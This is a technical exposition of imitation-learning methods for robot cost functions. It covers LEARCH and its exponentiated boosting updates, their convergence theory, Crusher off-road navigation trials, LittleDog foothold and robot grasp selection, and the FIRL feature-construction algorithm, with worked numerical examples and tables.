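The exponential keeps the learned costs positive, but the costs that the planner uses in training can still be negative because step 3 subtracts the loss afterwards. Under the simplest loss field, every cell off the demonstration starts at 1 − 1 = 0, so any reduction in its cost makes the result negative. Training with A* therefore requires smaller losses or a minimum value for the loss-augmented costs.

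Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, build the training set slightly differently than in the 2009 version. At each set of feature values, they first subtract the demonstration's visits from the planned path's. The sign of the difference becomes the label, and its size becomes the weight. If the planned path crosses five identical grass cells and the demonstration crosses three, the 2009 version produces five labels of +1 and three of −1, so a regression tree with a leaf for grass predicts their average, +0.25. The 2010 version produces a single label of +1 with weight 2, so the same leaf predicts +1, which is four times as large. The versions are equivalent for classifiers that can only output +1 or −1, but with regression trees they can learn at quite different speeds from the same paths and step size.

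### An example with two routes

Suppose a map has only two routes and one base feature, a vegetation score. The demonstration crosses six road cells, each with a score of 0.2. A shortcut crosses four grass cells, each with a score of 0.5. The loss is 0.5 for each grass cell and 0 for each road cell, the step size is 0.3, and the weak learner is a regression tree with one split.

| Rounds completed | Cost of a road cell | Cost of a grass cell | Demonstration | Shortcut | Shortcut minus loss |
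|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 4.44 | 5.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 3.29 | 7.29 | 5.29 |

At first the shortcut has the lower cost only because it is shorter. The tree splits between the two scores and predicts −1 for road and +1 for grass, so s becomes −0.3 on the road and +0.3 on the grass. After this round, the demonstration has a cost of 4.44 and the shortcut 5.40, so an ordinary planner would choose the demonstration. Training continues because the loss-augmented planner still assigns the shortcut a cost of 3.40. A second round with the same tree lowers the demonstration's cost to 3.29 and raises the shortcut's loss-augmented cost to 5.29. The loss-augmented planner then returns the demonstration, so the +1 and −1 labels cancel and the cost function stops changing.

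Neither path crossed any woods (score 0.9) or open water (score 0.05), so the costs of these two terrains depend entirely on the weak learner. The next table compares the tree with a linear regression that includes a constant term, again after two rounds.

| Terrain | Vegetation score | Cost with the tree | Cost with linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (unvisited) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
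| Road | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Woods (unvisited) | 0.9 | 1.82 | 9.03 |

Both cost functions reproduce the demonstration with the required margin. Avoiding one cell of woods is worth a detour of about three extra road cells with the tree and about 16 with linear regression. The linear model's estimate for woods looks more sensible, but it also gives water the lowest cost of any terrain on the map. More demonstrations on the same road and grass would not show which learner is right. The designer has to choose one that extends the costs plausibly, or collect demonstrations near woods and water.

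### The range of costs and when to stop

Each leaf of a regression tree outputs an average label between −1 and +1. With a step size of 0.3, the cost after ten rounds must therefore lie between e^(−3), about 0.05, and e³, about 20, so the highest possible cost is about 400 times the lowest. Adding the same outputs directly to the cost, instead of to its logarithm, would give a range from −2 to 4.

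The wider range changes which paths have the lowest cost. Take two paths of three cells each, the first with log-costs of 1, 1 and 1, and the second with 0, 0 and 2.5. The log-costs sum to 3 for the first path and 2.5 for the second, which favours the second. After exponentiation, the totals are 8.2 and 14.2, which favours the first, because the second path's one very bad cell outweighs its two good ones. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, point out that exponentiation would not change the choice if a robot were picking the single action with the best score, since it keeps scores in the same order. It would still change the effect of the margin during training.

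Ten rounds is an arbitrary figure, but the number of rounds matters because LEARCH drops linear MMP's penalty on large weights, and Ratliff and colleagues rely on early stopping instead. Each round can add detail to the cost function and widen its range, so fewer rounds give a simpler function with a narrower range. A more restricted weak learner has a similar effect because it adds less complexity per round.

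Early stopping limits the number of weak learners in gradient boosting. Fouillen, Boyer and Sangnier (2018), in *Proximal boosting and its acceleration*, observe that this number controls both how closely the model minimises the training error and how complex it becomes. The step size adjusts the balance between the two. In LEARCH, the designer must choose when to stop instead of setting a penalty or an inner linear fit, and the natural way to choose is to check performance on paths held out from training. Ratliff and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for choosing the weak learner.

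### Log-linear LEARCH

The simplest weak learner is linear regression on the base features. Each round adds a linear function to s, and a sum of linear functions is itself linear, so the cost function always has the form

c(f) = exp(w·f).

The algorithm stores only k weights, and the time needed to compute a cost doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With trees, each round adds another function to evaluate in every cell, which matters on a robot that has to update its map while driving.

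Ratliff and colleagues derive the weight update from the weighted squared error:

w ← w − η C⁻¹ g.

Here η is the step size and g is the demonstrations' feature totals minus those of the planned paths, as in linear MMP. The matrix C is the sum of f fᵀ over every step of both sets of paths, where f fᵀ is a table of the products of all pairs of feature values. Multiplying by the inverse of C adjusts for the features' sizes and for the overlap between them, so Ratliff and colleagues call C a whitening matrix. C changes every round because the planned paths change.

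Switching a feature from kilometres to metres, for example, makes its values 1,000 times larger. If it is the only feature, g becomes 1,000 times larger and C a million times larger, so the change in the weight is 1,000 times smaller and the change in the log-cost stays the same. Linear MMP's updates do depend on the units. The LEARCH update also largely avoids counting the same evidence twice when two features are almost identical, such as two similar blurred images. If the features are exactly identical, C has no inverse, and the regression needs an extra rule to choose among equally good weights.

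For the two routes, the features are the vegetation score and a constant 1. After two rounds, the weights are 4 and −1.4, so the cost is exp(4 × score − 1.4). Woods have a score of 0.9, so the exponent is 2.2 and the cost is 9.03.

On the greyscale photographs, log-linear LEARCH followed the expert's behaviour, while linear MMP drew nearly straight lines. Log-linear LEARCH also settled at a substantially lower objective value within 20 iterations than linear MMP reached in 300. However, the exponential cost function also had the benefit of the whitening matrix, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two improvements.

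A second comparison better isolates the effect of the exponential. Ratliff and colleagues used more realistic overhead features, including colour classes, texture and multispectral measurements. They trained both cost functions by boosting linear models, and clipped the linear function's costs at a minimum value. Log-linear LEARCH still had a significantly lower loss on held-out paths. Its wider range of costs is a plausible reason, although the clipping may also have hurt the linear method.

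However, exponentiation does not create conjunctions of features. For the driver who slows down near police, the cost would be exp(w₀ + w₁·fast + w₂·police). Driving fast multiplies this cost by e^(w₁) whether or not police are present. The log-linear version makes better use of the designer's features than linear MMP does, but the designer still has to add "fast and police" as a feature.

### Adding an occasional tree

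LEARCH can construct that feature in a separate feature-learning phase. It first runs linear rounds until they make no further progress. It then trains one nonlinear model, such as a regression tree, on the current labels and adds the model's output as a new feature. Linear rounds then resume, so later updates can strengthen, weaken or reverse the new feature's contribution.

MMPBoost also adds trees as features, but in every round. The phased version adds one only when the existing features have stopped helping, and can leave the final cost function mostly linear with a few exceptions. A leaf for "fast and police" with a weight of 2 would multiply the cost by about 7 whenever both conditions hold. The phased version was the best all-round choice for overhead maps of off-road terrain, where adding trees in every round tended to overfit.

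If the tree is grown only after the linear rounds stall, it can miss the conjunctions it is meant to find. Suppose all the base features are yes-or-no and the linear regression, which includes a constant, has nothing left to fit. Then, for every feature, the +1 and −1 labels balance exactly both among the cells where it is on and among those where it is off. No single split gives an immediate gain, so a tree-growing program that requires one stops. A program that tries two splits together can avoid this. Graded features are less of a problem, because a tree can separate mid-grey from dark and bright even when a linear model finds no upward or downward trend. In practice, the linear rounds may also stop before the labels balance exactly, which leaves the tree something to work with.

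### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Ratliff and colleagues support the exponential update with a result they call Theorem 3.1. It concerns an ideal version of the algorithm that follows the exact functional gradient instead of a weak learner's approximation. Let g(x) be that gradient at feature values x. The update multiplies the cost c(x) by exp(−αg(x)), so the cost changes by

v(x) = c(x) [ exp(−αg(x)) − 1 ].

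Where g is positive, lowering the cost reduces the objective, and the bracket is negative. Where g is negative, the bracket is positive. The cost therefore moves in the right direction at every point, and adding up these effects gives

−∫ g(x) v(x) dx > 0

unless the gradient is zero everywhere. Ratliff and colleagues conclude that some range of small steps will always reduce the objective. For MMP, that conclusion also depends on the planner's choice of path. If two paths tie, raising the cost of one can make the planner switch to the other, and the objective may rise even after a tiny step.

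The theorem leaves out the projection onto weak learners, as Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because LEARCH's labels count visits without regard to the current cost. Suppose one leaf of a new tree contains two kinds of terrain that earlier trees had separated. Within that leaf, the demonstration visits three cells costing 1 each, and the planned path visits two cells costing 10 each. With three labels of −1 and two of +1, the leaf predicts −0.2, and a step size of 0.3 lowers every cost in it by about 6 per cent. The demonstration's cost falls by 0.17 and the planned path's by 1.16. If the planner keeps the same path, the update worsens the objective, because the demonstration's cost exceeds the planned path's by about 1 more than before.

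The exact gradient would have lowered the cost of the first kind of terrain and raised the cost of the second, but a single leaf cannot do both. Multiplying each label's weight by the current cost would make this leaf raise the cost, because the planned cells would then count for 20 and the demonstrated ones for 3. This would be ordinary functional gradient descent on s, which has a different drawback.

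MMP's objective is convex in c but not in s. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. On the map with two routes, if the road's cost stays at 1 and only the log-cost of grass rises, the objective falls from 4 at a log-cost of 0 to 0 at a log-cost of 0.69, where the augmented shortcut costs as much as the demonstration. Halfway between these log-costs, the objective is 2.34, which is above the average of 2. A local minimum found by descent on s is therefore not guaranteed to be a global one.

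Exponentiated gradient descent on a plain list of weights avoids this problem because it uses the gradient with respect to the positive weights, not their logarithms. Ratliff and colleagues note that its convergence guarantees are similar to those of ordinary gradient descent. Once the projection is added, neither those guarantees nor Theorem 3.1 establishes that LEARCH converges.

### Convergence with weak learners

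The best available theory of the projection covers boosting that adds functions directly to the cost. Grubb and Bagnell measure how good a weak learner is by its edge, γ. A weak learner has edge γ if, for every gradient ∇ it might have to match, it can produce a function h with

⟨∇, h⟩ ≥ γ ‖∇‖ ‖h‖.

The edge is a lower limit on the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the weak learner's best match. An edge of 1 means every match is perfect, while with an edge of 0 the weak learner may make no progress. For yes-or-no classifiers, a positive edge is equivalent to always doing slightly better than chance on reweighted examples, the usual requirement in boosting.

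If the objective's curvature always lies between λ and Λ, both positive, then plain boosting multiplies the remaining gap to the best training error by at most 1 − γ²λ/Λ each round. With an edge γ of 0.2 and λ equal to Λ, the gap shrinks by at least 4 per cent a round and halves within about 17 rounds. MMP's objective doesn't meet this condition because, as a function of the costs, it consists of linear pieces, which have no curvature, joined at sharp corners where the planner switches paths.

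Plain boosting can fail on such corners even with a positive edge. In Grubb and Bagnell's example, where the error is 2|F(x₁)| + |F(x₂)|, it never corrects x₂. Repeated projection fixes this by training one weak learner in the first round, two in the second, and so on. From the second round onwards, one weak learner corrects x₁ and another corrects x₂.

Residual projection, which carries the unmatched part of the gradient forward, fits only one weak learner per round and can take slightly longer. If F starts positive at both inputs, the first gradient is 2 at x₁ and 1 at x₂. The weak learner fits x₁, which leaves 1 at x₂. If it fits x₁ again in the second round, the remainder at x₂ grows to 2. In the third round, the accumulated gradient is 3 at x₂ and at most 2 at x₁, so the weak learner corrects x₂.

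For general convex objectives, the average gap to the best training error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds of either method, so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. In a hundred rounds, repeated projection trains 5,050 weak learners, while residual projection trains 100. Each round of either method also requires a new gradient, which in MMP means running the planner on every map. For a given number of weak learners, repeated projection needs far fewer gradients, so it is attractive when planning is slow and training a small tree is quick.

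Grubb and Bagnell report their imitation-learning test only as a graph of held-out loss against the number of weak learners, without numerical results or discussion of how the methods differed. Because the graph does not show the number of planner runs, it does not settle how useful the remedies are for planning. The remedies' guarantees also require the objective to be convex in the function being boosted. This holds when trees add to c, as in plain additive boosting of MMP's objective, but not when they add to s, as in LEARCH.

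Later work confirms that corners are a general problem for boosting. Fouillen and colleagues fitted trees to noisy points on a sine curve using absolute error, which has a corner wherever a prediction equals its target. After 300 rounds, ordinary boosting was still stuck far from the data. Their alternative, proximal boosting, finds nearby predictions that would lower the error, then trains the weak learner to move towards them. For absolute error, the suggested move stops at the target instead of overshooting it. In MMP, finding the equivalent nearby costs would take repeated planning, because the cheapest path can change as the costs change.

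*Gradient Boosting on Stochastic Data Streams* (2017) finds that plain boosting also fails on objectives with corners when examples arrive one at a time, and adapts residual projection to that setting. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies a related form of boosting and proves a bound for convex objectives with corners. The bound has the same 1/√T rate plus a term for errors in matching the gradient, so it goes to zero only if those errors shrink on average.

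Relaxing convexity would bring the theory closer to LEARCH. *How to Boost Any Loss Function* (2024) relaxes it for classification, where each example's error depends only on the prediction for that example. MMP's objective does not separate this way because the planner compares whole paths, so changing the cost of one kind of terrain can change which cells the planned path crosses elsewhere on the map.

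## LEARCH on an off-road vehicle, a walking robot and a robot hand

Roboticists used LEARCH without a proof that it converges. Its longest trial was on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built to cross ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation without a driver. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the programme. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the programme's goal as getting a robot safely from one point to another in the least time, given waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart.

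Crusher's lasers and cameras covered only the nearest 60 metres or so. To choose a route over a kilometre of unfamiliar ground, it also needed a prior map, which engineers made from satellite or aerial images, elevation data and airborne laser scans. Software converted these sources into feature values for each map cell, and a cost function turned each cell's features into a single number. As it drove, Crusher merged the map's costs with those from its own sensors and replanned continually.

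Before LEARCH, people wrote that cost function by hand. Silver, Sofman and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation*, tested one such system over more than 50 km of driving. It used geometric data and a classifier trained on labelled terrain, and an engineer had to decide what each kind of terrain should cost. Ratliff and colleagues call setting these costs "somewhat of a black art", because it required a good understanding of the features, the planner and the desired behaviour at once. They estimate that it took several days per site. Silver and colleagues report one to two days for labelling and tuning, compared with one to two hours for drawing the example paths that LEARCH needed. Neither of their figures includes the time spent turning raw images and scans into features, which both approaches required.

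### Drawing paths on a satellite image

For the overhead maps, a demonstration was a line drawn on the image from a start to a goal. As in the first tests of linear MMP, examples that kept to roads and examples that stayed near trees produced different cost maps from the same features. LEARCH could also reuse the drawings when the available data changed, for example to learn a second cost function for a site with satellite images but no laser scans.

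The visit counts had to match the way the planner added up costs. Crusher's planner, Field D*, can cut across the corner of a cell, so Ratliff and colleagues counted each visit in proportion to the distance travelled through the cell. The planner also averaged costs over a radius around the vehicle to allow for its width. The cost of a path beside a tree therefore included part of the tree's cost, and the algorithm had to count the tree's cell as partly visited.

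### How many trees the cost function needed

Ratliff and colleagues compared the phased version of LEARCH, which worked best on these maps, with versions that used linear regression, neural networks or regression trees in every round. The fully nonlinear learners often matched the training paths better but the held-out paths worse. A linear function with "a handful of simple regression trees" did well on both. The researchers noticed that it resembled the cost functions engineers had been writing by hand, which were mostly linear with a few special cases.

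The cost of terrain may have been close to log-linear in these features, which included colour classes and texture measurements that already captured much of the nonlinearity. Or it may have been more complicated, and a few dozen drawn paths were not enough to determine it. Better performance on the training paths alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and Ratliff and colleagues give no separate scores for the four learners.

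A later experiment with Crusher's onboard sensors gives some support to the first reading. About 3 km of recorded driving gave Silver and colleagues hundreds of thousands of examples of places to drive and millions of places to avoid, although neighbouring examples must have been very similar. Adding a few trees still helped at first, but adding more began to hurt. With zero to nine trees, the loss on held-out paths stayed roughly between 0.57 and 0.61, so even the best number of trees made only a modest difference.

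The choice of base features seems to have mattered more. In a timed test on a 2 km² site, Silver and colleagues compared three cost maps.

| Cost map | Input to the cost function | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered by hand | Five terrain classes | 0.56 |
| Learned | The same five classes | 0.52 |
| Learned | The full set of features | 0.43 |

Learning the costs of the five classes, instead of tuning them by hand, lowered the loss by 0.04. Replacing the classes with the full features lowered it by another 0.09, because the classes had discarded information that mattered for driving. Producing the classes took 40 minutes of expert time and tuning their costs took another 20, while drawing the paths took 12. Designers usually want a few intuitive classes because they have to set the weights themselves. The result comes from only one site, but it is a good argument for leaving the simplification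 of features to the learner.

### Demonstrations that no cost function can explain

People rarely draw the best path exactly. Suppose someone draws a gentle curve of 60 cells across a uniform field of grass, where a straight line would take 50. Every cell has the same features and so the same cost, which means the straight line has a lower total cost under any positive cost function. LEARCH nevertheless counts 60 cells toward lowering the cost of grass and 50 toward raising it. It therefore lowers the cost each round, even though the planned path remains the same straight line. This can spoil the fit to other demonstrations in which the expert went out of his way to avoid grass.

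Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, dealt with this by normalising the gradient. In the simplest version, the algorithm divides each path's votes by the path's length. The curve's 60 votes then count for 1/60 each and the straight line's 50 for 1/50 each, so they cancel and the cost of grass doesn't change. Where the paths cross different terrain, the votes don't cancel and learning continues. In one illustration with three training paths, the cost of grass ended up about 12 per cent higher with this change, enough for the planner to reproduce a path it had previously missed.

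Ratliff and colleagues prove that the normalised step never points against the original one. Write U for the planned path's visit counts at each set of feature values and E for the demonstration's, and divide each by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). Then

⟨U − E, U/‖U‖ − E/‖E‖⟩ = (‖U‖ + ‖E‖)(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between U and E. This is positive unless the two paths visit the same kinds of terrain in the same proportions, in which case the normalised step is zero.

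Silver and colleagues state the same guarantee for division by the number of visits, but it can fail in that case. For example, a demonstration might cross 72 cells of grass and 48 of road, while the planned path crosses 61 and 39. The original gradient lowers the cost of grass by 11 units and that of road by 9. Once the counts are divided by their totals, 120 and 100, the step raises the cost of grass by 0.01 and lowers that of road by 0.01. The inner product of the two steps is then negative, at −0.11 + 0.09 = −0.02. This may do no harm, since the original gradient mostly reflected the demonstration's extra length, whose effect the repair is meant to remove. But it means the theorem doesn't cover the simpler version, which Ratliff and colleagues found to work about equally well.

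The experiments support the explanation. When a planner generated the demonstrations from a known cost function, which made every path optimal, normalising made little difference. When people drew the paths, normalising significantly improved results on held-out paths.

Smaller errors in the demonstrations can also distort the learned costs. If an expert draws a line a little too close to some trees, the planner's averaging includes the trees in the demonstration's cost, so LEARCH lowers the cost of the trees. Corridor constraints address this by treating the line as approximate. In each round, the algorithm finds the lowest-cost path within a set distance of the line and uses that path as the demonstration. In one example, this moved the path away from the trees and tripled their learned cost.

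The corridor has a mathematical price, because the objective for each map becomes

min over paths in the corridor {cost} − min over all paths {cost − loss}.

The cost of any fixed path is linear in the costs of its cells. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the original objective, which subtracts such a minimum, is convex in the costs. The corridor adds another minimum with a plus sign, which can make the objective non-convex.

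For example, suppose the corridor contains a ten-cell lane of grass and a ten-cell lane of gravel, and the best path outside it costs 5 after its loss is subtracted. Ignoring any loss inside the corridor, the objective is 10 − 5 = 5 if grass costs 1 per cell and gravel 3. Swapping the two costs also gives 5, but setting both to 2, halfway between, gives 20 − 5 = 15. The algorithm will tend to further reduce the cost of whichever lane starts with the lower cost, without any evidence about which one the expert preferred.

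Losing convexity matters less for LEARCH, because boosting the log-cost had already made the objective non-convex. Ratliff and colleagues report that the local minima were satisfactory with more than a few examples, which makes sense because other demonstrations can settle a choice that one corridor leaves open. The designer must still set the corridor's width. Narrow corridors improved the loss on held-out paths, while wide ones smoothed away real preferences.

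### Learned and engineered maps in the field

The largest offline comparison covered about 60 km² of satellite imagery at a resolution of 60 cm. A team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs drew the test paths. The average loss was 0.551 with the LEARCH map and 0.675 with the engineered one, a reduction of 18 per cent. (Silver and colleagues report a 23 per cent reduction, but that is how far the engineered loss exceeds the learned one.)

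The loss runs from 0 to 1 and grows with each planned cell's distance from the drawn path, so 0.551 is far from a perfect match. Some of that loss may come from routes that are just as good as the expert's. For example, a route round the other side of a wood can score close to 1.

Field tests avoid this problem by letting the vehicle drive. At two sites, several months apart, Crusher drove the same course once with each map. At the second site it also drove without a prior map.

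| Site and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther and faster, and its total cost was 23 per cent lower at the first site and 15 per cent lower at the second. The highest costs differed even more. At the second site, the worst spot Crusher crossed with the engineered map had more than twice the cost of the worst spot it crossed with no map.

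The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard perception system, which used a cost function that engineers had also tuned by hand. The system measured the ground at much higher resolution than the overhead data and had not been trained on the drawn paths, so its costs were a reasonable way to compare the maps, though they did not measure damage or danger. The same system also steered Crusher around nearby obstacles during the runs, so the costs show how well each map led the vehicle to ground that its own sensors rated as easy. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial and found that the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the improvement in speed was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

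LEARCH became the team's default method for making prior maps in 2007 and 2008. Crusher drove more than 600 km with these maps in tests the sponsor monitored, and hundreds more in other tests. This distance shows that the method was dependable enough for routine use across varied American terrain, but the evidence that it beat hand tuning comes from the much shorter comparisons.

### Learning from a driver

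The cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors was harder to match, because engineers had worked on it for more than three years. The team recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. Collecting the driving demonstrations for LEARCH took a few hours, compared with the hundreds that Silver and colleagues estimate went into this work.

Engineers again designed the base features, which included the height of objects, the density of laser returns at wheel level, at hull level and above the vehicle, and a classifier's estimate of whether something was solid. A safety operator drove Crusher by remote control while it recorded the raw sensor data. If someone later changed a feature, the software could recompute it from the recordings and learn a new cost function without another drive.

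A moving vehicle's knowledge of its surroundings keeps changing, so Silver and colleagues split each drive into moments. At each moment, the robot's planner used only what the sensors had seen so far, and the route the driver then took served as the demonstration. Occasionally these demonstrations were misleading. For example, if a driver headed into a dead end, saw it and turned round, the route recorded from the earlier moment looked like a deliberate detour. To find such cases, the researchers fitted an unusually flexible cost function to a single drive and discarded the moments it still explained badly. Removing about a tenth of one drive in this way slightly improved the results on other drives.

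They also had to decide which planner to use for learning. Crusher had a global planner, which ignored the vehicle's turning limits, and a local one, which chose among short manoeuvres that the vehicle could perform. The global planner can route around a rock with a tiny detour, so the rock needs only a slightly higher cost than the ground beside it. The local planner needs a wide swerve to avoid the rock, and will choose one only if the rock's cost is much higher. The team compared the cost functions over 295 stretches of driving each, more than 150 km in all.

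| Cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Safety stops per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The function learned with the global planner made Crusher faster but doubled the rate of safety stops. The base features and demonstrations were the same, so the problem came from training with one planner and driving with another. The version in the last row was trained on demonstrations in which each stretch of human driving had been replaced with the closest match the local planner could produce. With this version, Crusher drove faster than with the engineered function, reversed less and put less strain on its motors, with no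 significant difference in safety stops. The improvement in driving was small, but the learned function took far less labour to produce.

*Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (Silver, 2010) reports tests of the approach on several robots. Crusher's learned costs depended only on the terrain, but how a vehicle moves also matters. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) extended the method to preferences between manoeuvres. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the extended method again performed better than hand tuning and took less of the expert's time.

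### Choosing a foothold and a grasp

Ratliff and colleagues also used LEARCH for two problems in which the robot picks one action from a long list instead of planning a path. The four-legged LittleDog had to choose where to step next, and a three-fingered Barrett hand had to choose how to grasp an object from a given direction. In both cases the program could score every candidate and choose the one with the lowest cost. The weak learners were small neural networks.

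| | Footsteps | Grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 961 positions in a square ahead of the foot | 2,496 combinations of hand rotation, finger spread and distance from the object |
| Features of the action | Distance and squared distance to the three standing feet and to the foot's old position; a measure of the stability of the standing triangle; front or back foot | None |
| Features of the surroundings | Ground height at several levels of blur; curved surfaces fitted to the ground at two resolutions | Distances to the object along many rays from the fingertips and palm, reduced to 15 components |
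| Hidden units per network | 15 | 3 |
| Loss | Squared distance from the demonstrated foothold | Distance between matching fingertips |

An operator gave the footstep demonstrations by steering LittleDog over rough ground. On new ground, the learned costs favoured cracks, where the operator had found that the feet held better. On flat ground, where the terrain made no spot better than another, the robot still chose steps within comfortable reach. The researchers show these results as pictures, with no error rates, so it's hard to say how often the choices were good.

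The designers supplied the squared distance as well as the distance, although neural networks can learn a curve from the distance alone. They also supplied the stability measure, which a network would otherwise have had to derive from the positions of three feet. Adding these features by hand was probably sensible with small networks and limited data, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether boosting could have found them.

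Ratliff and colleagues' earlier version of the method for footsteps, in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, did not exponentiate the scores and worked only with a loss that levelled off at 1. The exponential version could use plain squared distance as its loss. Squared distance demands much larger margins for distant footholds, and the exponential version's wider range of costs could meet them.

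Later work on LittleDog automated some, but not all, of the engineering. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, planned footholds and body movements together, and report that a simple method for learning costs from demonstrations substantially reduced the work of designing them. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009) argues that designing terrain features for a weighted sum takes a lot of effort, and proposes using small height maps of the ground under a foothold instead.

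For grasping, a person working in simulation demonstrated 23 grasps on animal-like models with fins, legs and beaks. Ratliff and colleagues held out one example at a time and trained on the other 22. The ray measurements gave far more numbers than 22 examples could support, so the researchers used principal component analysis to keep only the 15 combinations of measurements that varied most. This selection doesn't take into account which features matter for a good grasp, so it discards a combination that varies little from one object to another even if the expert relied on it.

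The loss compared fingertip positions and ignored which finger was where, so two hand configurations that produced the same grasp by symmetry counted as equally good. Most predictions looked sensible, and they often resembled grasps that hold an object by enclosing it.

In the earlier paper, which used a slightly different set of shape features, the hand gripped a model shark by its flat fins. A person would avoid them because real fins bend, but the features described only shape, and on a rigid statue the fins would have been a reasonable place to grip. Boosting could not separate a stiff plate from a flexible fin of the same shape, just as it could not separate a road from a roof of the same grey, so someone had to notice the mistake and add a measurement of flexibility.

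## FIRL: features as logical conjunctions

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) designed FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) for cases where the designer can supply a large collection of base features but doesn't know which matter. FIRL also needs demonstrations and a Markov decision process that is complete except for its reward. It starts with no features, whereas MMPBoost starts with the designer's full list and adds to it. A base feature can affect FIRL's reward only if a regression tree tests it. FIRL returns a reward function and the features it constructed, each a conjunction of base features.

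The algorithm alternates between two steps. The optimisation step assigns each state a reward so that the demonstrated actions are the best. The fitting step grows a regression tree on those rewards and turns each leaf into a feature. The next optimisation step favours rewards that these features can express.

### Finding a reward for every state

In linear MMP the unknowns are k weights. In FIRL's optimisation step they are the reward R(s) of each state and its value V(s), meaning the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s onwards. Write P(s′|s,a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a, and γ for the discount factor. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the reward depends only on the state. If the expert takes action a in state s, then

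V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. For every state, visited or not, and every available action b,

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) V(s′).

The first condition sets the value of the state equal to the value of the expert's action, and the second prevents any other action from having a higher value. Both are linear in the unknowns because the probabilities and the discount factor are given. A reward of zero everywhere would satisfy both, so the value of the expert's action must also exceed the values of the alternatives by a margin.

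A great many rewards meet these conditions, and FIRL chooses among them by how well its current features can express them. Each state belongs to exactly one constructed feature, so the features divide the states into groups, and a weighted sum of them gives every state in a group the same reward. The closest such reward to R replaces each state's reward with its group's average. FIRL therefore minimises

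Σ over states ( R(s) − average of R over the group containing s )².

Minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions is a quadratic program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum. If the minimum is zero, the current features can explain the demonstrations. Otherwise, the remaining error is concentrated in groups that combine states with different rewards.

The second condition is slightly weaker than the true definition of value, under which a state's value equals the total from its best action. The inequality also lets V(s) be too high in states the expert never visited. This is harmless if each action has only one possible outcome, because the expert's actions then lead only to other demonstrated states until the recording ends, and the first condition ties the values of those states to the rewards actually collected. An overestimate elsewhere only makes the alternatives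 look better than they are, and the expert's action has to beat them anyway.

If outcomes are random, the overestimate can make the expert's action look better instead. Suppose that half the time this action leads to a dead end that the demonstrations never enter and where the reward is always zero. The dead end's true value is 0, but with γ = 0.9 the inequality requires only that V be at least 0.9V, so a value of 10 is also allowed. The program can then add 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the value of the expert's action, a reward that no driver would ever collect. The demonstrated policy may therefore not be the best one under the resulting reward.

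### Growing the tree

The fitting step treats the rewards R(s) as data. The tree-growing program tries each base feature as a test, splits the states into those that pass and those that fail, and keeps the test that most reduces the squared differences between the rewards and their group averages. It then does the same within each group. A leaf contains the states with the same test results along one branch, so its feature is the conjunction of those results.

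Suppose the driver who slows down for the police is on a road with ten stretches, three of which have police. The car can be fast or slow on each stretch, which makes 20 states, and it always moves on to the next stretch, whatever its speed. The expert drives slowly on the three stretches with police and fast on the other seven. The margin is set so that the demonstrated speed must earn at least 1 more than the other speed on each stretch. The first optimisation step starts with all 20 states in one group and finds the most uniform rewards that satisfy these conditions, which are +0.5 for the demonstrated speed and −0.5 for the other.

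The sum of squared differences is then 20 × 0.25 = 5. Splitting on "fast" puts seven rewards of +0.5 and three of −0.5 on one side, with an average of 0.2, and the reverse on the other. This reduces the sum to 4.2. Splitting on "police" leaves the sum at 5, since both sides still average zero. The tree therefore tests "fast" first. Testing "police" within each side separates the rewards perfectly.

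| First test | Second test | Constructed feature | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: yes | Police: no | fast and not police | 7 | +0.5 |
| Fast: yes | Police: yes | fast and police | 3 | −0.5 |
| Fast: no | Police: yes | not fast and police | 3 | +0.5 |
| Fast: no | Police: no | not fast and not police | 7 | −0.5 |

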